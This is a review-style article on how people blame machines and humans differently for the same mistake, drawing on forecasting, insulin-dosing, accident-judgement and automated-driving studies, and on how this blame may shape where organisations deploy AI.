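# Unequal Blame for Machine and Human Mistakes, and Its Effect on Where AI Is Used

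## How blame can change the decision to use a machine

People often react differently to the same mistake depending on whether a person or a machine made it. A difference in how much they blame each is called blame asymmetry, and it can affect where organisations use artificial intelligence (AI). A manager who expects more trouble over a machine's mistake than over an employee's has a reason to keep the employee, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. People can also blame the machine less than they would a person, or blame someone who was working with it.

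A radiologist or an AI program could miss the same small tumour on a mammogram, and the woman would be sent home either way. But the women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* accepted a radiologist's miss far more readily than an AI's. They felt that people make mistakes, but that technology in a hospital should work. Two of them had a stronger argument, that one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day, while a fault in a program repeats itself.

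The hospital would probably also respond differently to the two mistakes. It might review the radiologist's case and have her back at work the next morning. If the program made the mistake, the hospital might switch it off, or keep it and have every result signed by a radiologist, who could then be blamed for the program's next miss.

People might not actually blame the program. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants imagined mistakes by a bank's lending team, such as discrimination against loan applicants. Some read about two human teammates, others about a human and an AI doing the same work. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They saw the AI as having less autonomy, which seems to have left the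 human as the one with real discretion. The cases were imagined and the researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

### Blame, trust and tolerance

Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault, morally or in law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, draws on an account by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Blame is distinct from causation. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI as more of a cause than the human involved (73 for the AI, 60 for the human) but blamed them about equally (65 and 62). These ratings are averages across three versions of the case, and the split in blame varied considerably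 between versions.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on someone or something, and people do not always act on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and argue that trust scores do not show whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A person may have to use a system they distrust. Besides trust, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other motives for relying on AI, such as saving time.

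Error tolerance is the rate or severity of mistakes people will accept before they want a decision-maker restricted or replaced. The evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard is mixed. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal 2022 poll, taken at a morning conference, of 44 staff in a Danish radiology department. They would accept mistakes in 11.3% of knee X-ray reports from people and 6.8% from AI. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany for *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*. The respondents wanted few errors from either algorithms or experts, and there was no consistent difference between the errors they would accept from each.

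A recent Swedish survey shows how these attitudes can differ. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) wrote to 500 physicians and 500 other adults to find the lowest accuracy they would accept from medical AI. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, both groups wanted it to be more accurate than humans but trusted it only moderately. Fewer than half of the physicians and under a third of the public replied. Even if everyone had replied, their answers about accuracy and trust would not establish whom they would blame for a missed heart attack.

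Researchers confuse the three fairly often. Nyilasy and colleagues cite the 2015 experiments that made algorithm aversion famous as evidence that people readily blame algorithms, but those experiments recorded which forecaster people chose to use. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, name "asymmetrical forgiveness" as one cause of the aversion, but they mostly describe people's willingness to go back to a source of bad advice. People can stop using something without blaming it, as when they throw out a faulty thermometer.

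### Choosing a machine and checking it

Algorithm aversion means choosing a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Sunstein and Gaffe note that writers also use the term when nobody knows which performs better, and even when the human performs better, in which case avoiding the algorithm seems sensible.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, so that its errors go uncaught. A person may act on bad advice, or may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

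Algorithm aversion and automation bias can occur together, because aversion mainly affects whether people choose a machine and automation bias affects whether they check it. They are opposites only for a single piece of advice, which nobody can wrongly accept and wrongly reject at once. A hospital board might refuse for years to buy a program that reads scans better than its staff do. Once the program is in use, a tired radiologist with eighty scans left might accept everything it marks as normal without checking. Both errors can also appear in one experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials and followed wrong advice in 9% or fewer. Evidence of aversion therefore doesn't show that people will check a machine's output, and officials may approve it unchecked even when the public dislikes algorithms.

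Human oversight, the usual remedy for automation bias, is a person's power and practical ability to check, correct or stop a machine's decision. An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the amended text of that article of the EU's AI Act, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, gives December 2027 as the start for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. A stop button is easy to require, but the person overseeing the system may lack the time or information to use it well.

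### Who decides to use it

Deployment is an organisation's decision to put an AI system to work on real cases, including how much freedom to give it. Staff may still choose not to use the system. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the organisation's choice to buy and install a tool from the individual's voluntary choice to consult it regularly. Reliance comes after both, and is how often the individual drops an initial judgement in favour of the machine's. The paper's evidence is 16 interviews across journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, which show what professionals worry about but are too few to show how common each worry is.

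Much of the worry is about blame. The interviewees mentioned lawsuits, professional licences and "the reputational risk of being wrong". One asked who would be liable for a clinical model's mistake: the AI, the company behind it, the health system that bought it, or the doctor at the end of the process. Another noted that clinicians carry malpractice insurance and algorithms do not obviously have any. Some vendors offer to compensate law firms for chatbot errors, but the lawyer is still responsible to the client.

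Blame cost refers to the lawsuits, sanctions, and damage to reputation or career that a mistake brings to the person or organisation that chose the decision-maker, apart from the harm itself. A hospital and its doctors face different blame costs for the same mistake. If the hospital can leave liability with its doctors, buying the program looks safer to the hospital, but consulting it looks riskier to the doctors. An organisation could therefore willingly buy a tool that its staff avoid, though an interview study cannot show how often this happens.

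### A threshold for choosing the machine

A small model makes the effect of blame easier to see. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose someone has to pick a human or a machine for a job, and leave running costs aside. The machine wins when

e_m (H + v_m B_m) < e_h (H + v_h B_h)

Here e is the error rate, and the subscripts m and h stand for machine and human. H is the harm from a mistake that falls on whoever chooses between the two, and B is the blame cost. Visibility, v, is the chance that someone notices the mistake and traces it to the decision-maker that made it. Each side is an error rate multiplied by the expected loss from one error.

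Suppose H is 100, and blame adds 20 for a visible human mistake and 300 for a visible machine mistake. If every mistake is visible, the total is 120 for a human mistake and 400 for a machine mistake. Someone trying to minimize the total would use the machine only if it made less than 120/400, or 30%, as many errors as the human, and would reject a machine that made half as many.

Suppose people trace only 5% of the machine's mistakes to the machine, but still see all of the human's. A machine mistake then has an expected cost of 100 + 0.05 × 300 = 115. The threshold becomes 120/115, so a decision-maker would choose the machine even if it made up to about 4% more mistakes than the human. The expected costs of a machine mistake and a human mistake are equal when people trace one in fifteen of the machine's mistakes to it, or just under 7%. Below that share, the decision-maker would choose a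 machine that is slightly worse than the human.

The second calculation assumes that only the machine's mistakes are hidden. If just 5% of the human's mistakes come to light as well, the costs are 101 for the human and 115 for the machine, so the machine has to make about 12% fewer errors than the human, rather than 70% fewer. With these blame costs, poor monitoring of both reduces how much better the machine has to be, but a machine that makes more errors than the human can be chosen only if its mistakes are less visible than the human's.

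Savings on running costs can also lead to a machine being preferred when it makes more errors than a human. Suppose the human errs in one case out of a hundred and the machine saves 1 unit per case, a hundredth of H. If visibility is 5% for both, the machine is preferred even with up to about 75% more errors than the human.

H includes only the harm that falls on whoever chooses between the human and the machine. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a house. When an organisation bears less of the damage, its choice depends more on who finds out about the mistake. If H is 10 instead of 100, the machine must make fewer than 10% of the human's errors to be chosen under full visibility. With 5% visibility for the machine alone, it can make almost 20% more errors than the human and still be chosen.

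### How blame moves deployment

The most obvious way blame can affect the decision is through its size. An interviewee in the study by Yu and colleagues said that a human mistake is easy to justify, for example by saying that someone failed to do their due diligence, whereas an algorithm's mistake "is harder to explain". If that is typical, it increases the blame for a machine's mistake. But the model's figures of 300 and 20 are arbitrary, and it isn't clear that machines get more blame than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* contrasts two studies of driving. In one, people put less blame on the automated member of a team when both drivers erred, and in the other, automated drivers got more blame in every situation tested. If the two figures in the model are swapped, with full visibility, a machine can be chosen even when it makes more than three times as many errors as the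 human.

Visibility works differently, because an organisation can escape heavy blame when mistakes go unnoticed, without anyone becoming more forgiving. A car crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report, but an applicant who receives a wrong refusal letter may never learn that the decision was wrong. Several of the same interviewees said that the lack of explanations makes an AI's mistakes harder to spot. Opacity may therefore increase the blame for mistakes that are discovered while reducing the number discovered, and it is hard to say in advance which effect is larger. An organisation can also change how visible mistakes are. Regular audits expose more of them, which can make an honest organisation more reluctant to use the machine.

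Blame can also fall on someone else. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports experiments in which observers held people more responsible for an AI's mistake when a manual mode existed, even if there was no time to use it. In the model, an organisation that can pass 95% of the machine's blame cost to an operator is left with 15 instead of 300. That gives the same threshold as 5% visibility, even though everyone can see the mistake. The transfer makes using the machine worse for the operator by the same amount, which gives a worker reason to refuse the tool or, if they can't refuse, to be careful about what they sign.

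Blame may keep AI out of closely watched settings and let it into poorly watched ones, which can be checked against real cases. It would count against this idea if organisations readily adopted AI where every mistake makes the news and the company bears the consequences, or held back where nobody traces the errors. A match between blame and deployment would not be enough to confirm it, since organisations tend to use cheap software where there is a lot of paperwork, whoever gets the blame.

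## Reactions to the same error in forecasting, accident and insulin studies

The best-known evidence that people turn against a machine after seeing it err comes from forecasting. For *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which 2,367 participants bet on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in all five, but participants who had seen its forecasts bet on it less often than those who hadn't.

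### Betting on a forecaster

In the first study, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. They read details from real applications, such as test scores and work experience, and had to predict each student's eventual percentile rank among their classmates. They also learned that the admissions office had a model, built from the records of hundreds of past students, that also predicted these ranks.

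Before the bet, three groups did a practice round with 15 applicants. One group made their own forecasts and then saw the right answers, another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, and the third saw how both they and the model performed. A control group skipped the round. Everyone then made a single choice of whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their pay for all ten new applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

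The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers changed the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b ran online with 410 and 1,036 people, and the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The bet covered a single forecast, which paid $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for every rank it was off. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

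The table gives the effect of seeing a forecaster at work. The figures for bets compare people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published test statistics. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the fall is the difference in confidence between everyone who saw that forecaster and everyone who didn't.

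| Study | Human alternative | Fewer bets on the model (percentage points) | Fall in confidence in the model | Fall in confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, student success | oneself | 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3a, airline passengers | oneself | 13 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3b, airline passengers again | oneself | 15 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4, student success | a stranger | 24 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The humans' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and almost twice as large in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 610 saw the model do better in the practice round. Even they bet on it less than people who had never seen it forecast, although in Study 3a that difference could have been due to chance. In Study 1 the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own, so betting on themselves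 cost them only about $0.40.

After people saw the model make errors, their confidence in it fell to roughly the level of their confidence in the human, but not below it. Most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human, so people seem to have needed clearly more confidence in the model to bet on it.

Another measure suggests that people judged the model and themselves more evenly. In Study 3b, people who had skipped the practice round expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves 17. Among people who had seen the relevant forecaster perform, the estimates were roughly half as high, at about 15 for the model and 8 for themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched only the model also put themselves at 9, so part of what everyone learned was probably that the task is hard. People do seem to have lowered their opinion of human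 forecasts, but their confidence in those forecasts barely fell.

These studies measured trust and choice, and didn't ask participants whether the model was at fault. A bad forecast cost participants a dollar at most. Dietvorst and colleagues describe people seeing humans and algorithms "make the same mistake", but the humans' mistakes were usually bigger. That makes the loss of confidence in the model more surprising, but it also means the studies can't show how people respond to identical errors.

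The paper predicts that people will be much more willing to accept algorithms when they don't see the errors, or don't see the algorithm at all, as with patients in a doctor's office. This corresponds to the visibility term in the threshold model, except that here visibility affects trust instead of blame.

### Judging an accident

César Hidalgo's experiments address blame more directly. He and his colleagues wrote scenarios in which a person or a machine makes the same mistake. For example, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, or a tsunami alert system fails to warn a coastal town. *How humans judge machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) uses 80 such scenarios. According to Hidalgo's account in Scientific American, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, thousands of Americans scored the scenarios for harm, intention and moral wrongness.

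The team then fitted a statistical model that predicts the wrongness score from the harm and intention scores. Wrongness rose almost entirely with harm for machines, but with harm multiplied by intention for people. Hidalgo summarizes this as "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In a made-up example where both scores run from 0 to 1 and the harm is 0.9, a person who clearly didn't mean it, with an intention of 0.1, gets a wrongness score of 0.09, and one who clearly did, with an intention of 0.9, gets 0.81. A machine would get about the same score in both cases.

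This makes machines look worse in accidents, especially when someone gets hurt, but *How Humans Judge Machines* also reports that participants judged humans more harshly than machines in scenarios about unfairness. Differences in perceived intention explained most of the unfairness result, but not the harsher view of machines that cause physical harm. That is consistent with the slogan if people see little intention in accidents caused by either humans or machines, but excuse only the humans because of it.

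Delegating work to AI also tended to shift responsibility to people higher in the chain of command. If this holds outside imagined scenarios, a manager who replaces an employee with a program takes on some of the blame the employee would have received.

The participants were bystanders who rated the wrongness of invented events at no cost to themselves. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 people, who paid their own money to punish unfair machines just as often as unfair humans. Unfair treatment isn't the same as a mistake, but Hidalgo's participants also judged unfair humans more harshly than unfair machines. That gap did not appear in the punishment experiments, so a difference in moral ratings may not carry over into what people do.

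### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found people leaning towards the machine. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half believed that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

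weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way toward an algorithm's advice and 30% of the way toward other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 would have moved to 152 on an algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's. The preference for algorithms also appeared in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction, where an algorithm might seem unsuitable. When the team asked other researchers to predict the attraction result, they expected people to prefer human advice.

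The two sets of findings mostly fit together. The advice in the photograph experiment was nearly perfect, and participants had no record of its errors. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen any forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. Later writers have cited the 2015 studies as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but the studies didn't show that. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants evaluate answers to economic questions, with varying information about who or what had written them, and found no systematic preference for the human answers.

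In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants who learned that an AI and a human forecaster had previously made the same error did not abandon the AI. When they learned about only one forecaster's error, their aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. Participants turned away from the AI when its error was larger than they expected from a human. An error that was merely larger than they expected from the AI wasn't enough. For example, someone who expects an AI to be off by 2 and a human by 10 would keep an AI that is off by 6, even though it did worse than expected, but would drop one that is off by 12.

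This could explain a good part of the 2015 result. People who had seen only the model greatly overestimated how good the human was, so it was sensible for them to go back to the human. It doesn't explain why people who watched both forecasters, and saw the model do better, still bet on it less. This is speculation, but people may react differently to hearing that two forecasters had the same error than to watching a model miss fifteen times in a row.

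Some newer evidence suggests that people forgive machines less. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarises two experiments in which an AI or a human expert gave accurate estimates, then a badly wrong one, and in some versions apologised. After an apology, the weight that people put on the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. Their confidence in the two did not differ in the same way. The AI's larger fall might partly reflect a higher starting point, since people in the photograph experiment initially gave an algorithm more weight. In the weight-guessing task, an apology that blamed something outside the adviser, such as the information fed into it, restored reliance on the AI more than on the human.

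Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert*, looked for the same pattern. They predicted that following wrong advice would put people off an algorithm more than a human expert, but it did not. Their 212 participants imagined following or rejecting advice about plane tickets, a winter jacket and shares, always with a bad outcome. Overall, participants were more willing to use the expert again. The scenarios were hypothetical and the sample was small, so this is weak evidence against the effect, though the apology experiments are not obviously stronger.

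People can also keep relying on a machine after it has failed. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* describes a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced. Nearly three in five participants followed a robot into deadly danger after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes. This result alone doesn't show whether they would have abandoned a human guide sooner, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop relying on a machine after one visible error.

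### Insulin doses

The largest test, Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, analysed 221,000 real insulin dosing decisions by patients who could rely on an algorithm or on their own judgement. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm after it made a mistake, but by less than they increased it after a mistake of their own. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people lost faith in algorithms faster than in themselves. A patient who saw an equal number of both kinds of mistake would gradually use the algorithm more.

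Lin's study added a controlled laboratory experiment to find out why this contradicted the earlier work. Feedback favoured the human in one-shot decisions, as in 2015, but favoured the algorithm in repeated decisions, as it had with the patients. The same kind of mistake can therefore push people towards either the human or the algorithm.

One possible reason is that people in the first forecasting study had to choose one forecaster for all ten forecasts, with no feedback along the way, whereas a patient with diabetes needs another dose in a few hours and can try the algorithm again with little commitment. The patient also keeps making mistakes, and each one is a reason to try the algorithm again.

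The field data is hard to interpret because patients decide when to use the algorithm, and a bad blood sugar reading can come from misjudging a meal as easily as from a bad dose. Patients who disliked the algorithm from the start may rarely have used it. The laboratory experiment helps because it found the same reversal under controlled conditions. The field data is probably better evidence about everyday reliance on a tool than a one-off bet for a few dollars. But it is weak evidence about blame, since the patients were choosing for themselves and didn't have to defend the choice to anyone.

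### Why a machine's error might count for more

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so any error shocks them. Stachowicz and Idzikowska trace this to a 2007 idea called the "perfect automation schema". The 2015 participants expected the model to make 30 exact hits out of 50, which was too many but far from perfect, and they also expected too much of themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found little support for a variant of this explanation, that people want a perfect forecast and think only a human might deliver one. In every group they asked, participants thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. Even among people in Study 3b who rated the model as more perfect than themselves, 63% of those who hadn't seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

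Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later found, in experiments that Chicago Booth describes, that people care most about the first bit of error and less about each further bit, so the step from perfect to 2 off feels bigger than the step from 10 off to 12 off. This leads people to prefer forecasts whose errors vary more. Suppose, as an illustration, that an error feels as bad as its square root. A model that is always off by 4 then feels like 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but feels like only 1.5 on average. People with this preference would choose the person, and seeing the model's steady small errors would put them off using it.

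In these experiments, people became more likely to choose their own predictions over an algorithm's as a task became more uncertain, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought they had a better chance of being exactly right. This seems to conflict with the 2015 finding, where people thought the model had the better chance. A preference for variance may explain behaviour in very uncertain tasks, but not the results of the original studies.

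The 2015 participants also rated humans above the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, a past error would be a poorer guide to a human's next forecast than to a model's. Dietvorst has suggested that people may be more forgiving of machine-learning systems because these can improve, but he had not tested this idea.

### Who is compared with whom, and what people know

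People's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends a lot on which human is the alternative. People in the 2015 studies bet on the model more often against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares two separate experiments. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. They also found that national security professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. This could matter for deployment, because the staff whose judgement a machine would replace often have a say in whether to use it. But the insulin patients were also choosing between an algorithm and themselves, and over repeated doses their own errors worked in the algorithm's favour.

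*AI aversion or appreciation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable than humans and didn't think the decision needed tailoring to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents this as a way to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings. That may well be right, since people who watch an algorithm make mistakes may conclude that it isn't very capable. But the analysis pools general preferences between AI and humans, so it can't isolate the effect of an error.

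Other reviews also find that the setting matters. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) reports an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations against AI across 440 results from two decades of experiments, and argues that the resistance is changing quickly and often comes from how researchers study it. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing and found that customers may be sceptical of them but value their performance. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce the aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23.

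Finally, it matters whether people have to act on their judgement. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. The forecasters and the insulin patients had to decide, and had their own money or health at stake. Hidalgo's participants were bystanders, as are most people who hear about a machine's mistake on the news. The bystanders' reaction may be the one a company worries about, even if its product's daily users have already forgiven the mistake.

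## Cars with a human and a machine at the wheel

The forecasters and patients in the last section chose between a person and an algorithm, but in many cars on the road today, a person and a machine share the driving. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, while the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over if it fails. In this arrangement, called shared control, either can act to prevent harm. If such a car kills someone, people can blame the driver, the machine or both, and the company that built the car has an interest in how they divide the blame.

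### Dividing the blame for one crash

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imagined crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to watch and step in if the main driver made an error. Either could be a human or a machine. Autopilot works like a machine with a human backup, while Toyota's Guardian, which can take over from a person in an emergency, is closer to a human with a machine backup.

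In Study 1, 786 Americans each read about one type of car and two crashes. In one crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into a pedestrian, so only the backup driver made a mistake. In the other, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing, so both drivers made a mistake. Participants then rated, on 100-point scales, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers analysed the two ratings together.

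When only one driver erred, that driver received about 64 points more blame than the other, and whether that driver was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. When both erred, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine. The human's role mattered much less, so people were not simply blaming whoever had the last chance to save the pedestrian.

Blame for the machine also depended on who shared the car with it. A machine that was driving received a blame score of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human. A machine acting as backup scored 68 when the main driver was another machine and 53 when the main driver was a human. The machine behaved identically each time. Study 2 added a car with no backup, driven only by a machine, and that machine scored 76. A machine with a human backup scored 60, and a machine backing up a human scored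 49.

The table shows how much more blame the human got than the machine when both made a mistake. The first three studies combined ratings of blame and causation, and the last two measured only blame.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | dilemma, one death or five | 3.6 |
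| 4 | 375 | mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | mock news article | 2.6 |

Studies 4 and 5 had the same set-up, but Study 4 recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, while Study 5 used a representative sample of the US population. The gap between the human's blame and the machine's was three quarters smaller in Study 5. Most demographic groups in that study still leaned towards blaming the human more, so the direction of the result seems fairly reliable, but a gap of 2.6 points is small when the machine scored about 66. Study 5 also had no car driven only by machines, so it can't show that a human's presence lowered the machine's blame among the general public.

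### Why the researchers expected too little blame

Awad and colleagues concluded that the public was more likely to under-react than over-react to faulty automation in shared-control cars. Public anger puts pressure on regulators, and juries help set safety standards by deciding what carmakers must pay for. If the public and juries blame the human, manufacturers have less reason to fix the machine.

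The paper compares this with American car safety before the 1960s, when manufacturers were largely free of liability for injuries to people in their cars because careless drivers were blamed. Regulation then introduced "crashworthiness", the principle that a car should limit injuries even if its driver causes the crash. The paper suggests that federal rules may again be needed, because juries will tend to excuse the manufacturer. This prediction about juries seems too confident, given the result in the representative sample.

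The researchers found one kind of crash in which the machine got more blame than the human: a person is driving correctly, and a machine backup swerves into someone. They warned that makers of Guardian-type cars should prepare for the legal consequences. They found no equivalent for Autopilot-type cars in these studies. If the machine errs and the human misses it, the human gets slightly more blame, and if the human wrongly takes over, the human gets nearly all of it. A company that cared only about blame would therefore prefer to have the machine drive and the human supervise, even if the reverse were safer.

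### Studies with different results

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers overall, but each car in their studies had only one driver, human or machine. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read several stories in which the driver made a mistake and crashed. Some situations were simple and some complex, and the second study added novel ones that a driver would rarely meet. The second study's results for simple situations were inconclusive.

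The difference was only a few points. The complexity of the situation mattered far more. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones. Participants also thought a mistake was more likely when the machine was driving, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people blame machines because they expect them to be perfect.

These results don't really contradict those of Awad and colleagues, who found that the machine's blame fell when there was a human to share it, because a car with only one driver has nobody else at the wheel to blame. The extra blame for machines may not last once people know more about the crash. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, gave 2,647 people a vague account of a crash involving either a self-driving car or a human taxi driver. At first,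 people blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the human driver, by 64 to 60. After they learned five more facts, such as whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it, the difference disappeared.

Jurors hear far more than five facts, so a small initial bias against the machine probably matters more in news coverage than in court. But the same participants gave the company behind the self-driving car 68 points of blame and the human driver's taxi company 35. A company that replaces its driver with a machine can expect more blame, even if people judge the two drivers equally.

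*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the discount for machines. Across three studies, 628 participants judged cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Participants put more blame on whichever one had violated a norm, and this effect was no different for humans and machines. In the third study, blaming one more meant blaming the other less, regardless of which was the human.

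This agrees with what Awad and colleagues found when only one driver erred, but it provides no evidence that people blame a machine less. Meier and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to human standards when they see them as acting autonomously. A machine that shares a car with a human may seem less autonomous, which could explain the reduced blame. It is also possible that the reduction is real but small, since three studies with 628 people in total could easily fail to detect a gap of 2.6 points.

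### Blame without much control

The human in the Awad crashes had a real chance to save the pedestrian. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Mads Arnestad and colleagues, is about people who had left the task to an AI. Dinerstein (2024) describes the experiments in *The Illusion of Control*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car, safer than a human driver, that swerved into another car and badly hurt both drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and half that it also had a manual mode, which the owner hadn't used.

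Participants condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable if the car had a manual mode. With or without a manual mode, they held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. The researchers found the same pattern with a robot surgeon, an AI radiologist and a stock-picking robot. In a later experiment with 454 Americans, participants blamed the owner even when the AI was less likely to err than a human. A manual mode made people more likely to think the owner had helped cause the accident, and that it might not have happened if the owner had been driving.

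Drivers who are meant to supervise the car get more of the blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read about a car that had been driving itself for a long time, encountered an unfamiliar situation and told its driver to take over immediately. The driver failed and the car crashed. In the fitted model, participants rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's on a 100-point scale, and about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's.

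Some drivers in these stories had been browsing podcasts or reading news on the car's screen, while others had been thinking about dinner or a holiday. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they didn't blame the driver any less or the manufacturer any more. Drivers who had chosen the distraction got about as much blame as those whose minds had wandered. Participants gave drivers most of the responsibility even when they had been paying full attention.

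People seem to put some blame on a car's user even when the user cannot control the car. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants about cars that had injured a pedestrian. Participants held the users of driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers, although neither could control the car. Participants did not think the driverless car's users had more control, so something else must explain the extra blame.

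### The crashes in Tempe and Key Largo

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes an operator who has little control but takes the blame, which protects the company. It is named after the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. An attentive driver who is suddenly asked to take over, as in the study by Beckers and colleagues, is a good example, though real crashes are less clear-cut.

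In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Awad and colleagues, the car's software detected the need to brake a few seconds before the crash, but the car did not brake, and the safety driver braked too late. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

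The criminal blame therefore went to the human, but she may have had more than a little control. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, supervising automation, and the Board also criticised the company's safety culture, including its failure to deal with the inattention that comes from this task.

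Prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber, but blame for the crash still harmed the company. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days of the crash, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, though the unit was also losing a great deal of money.

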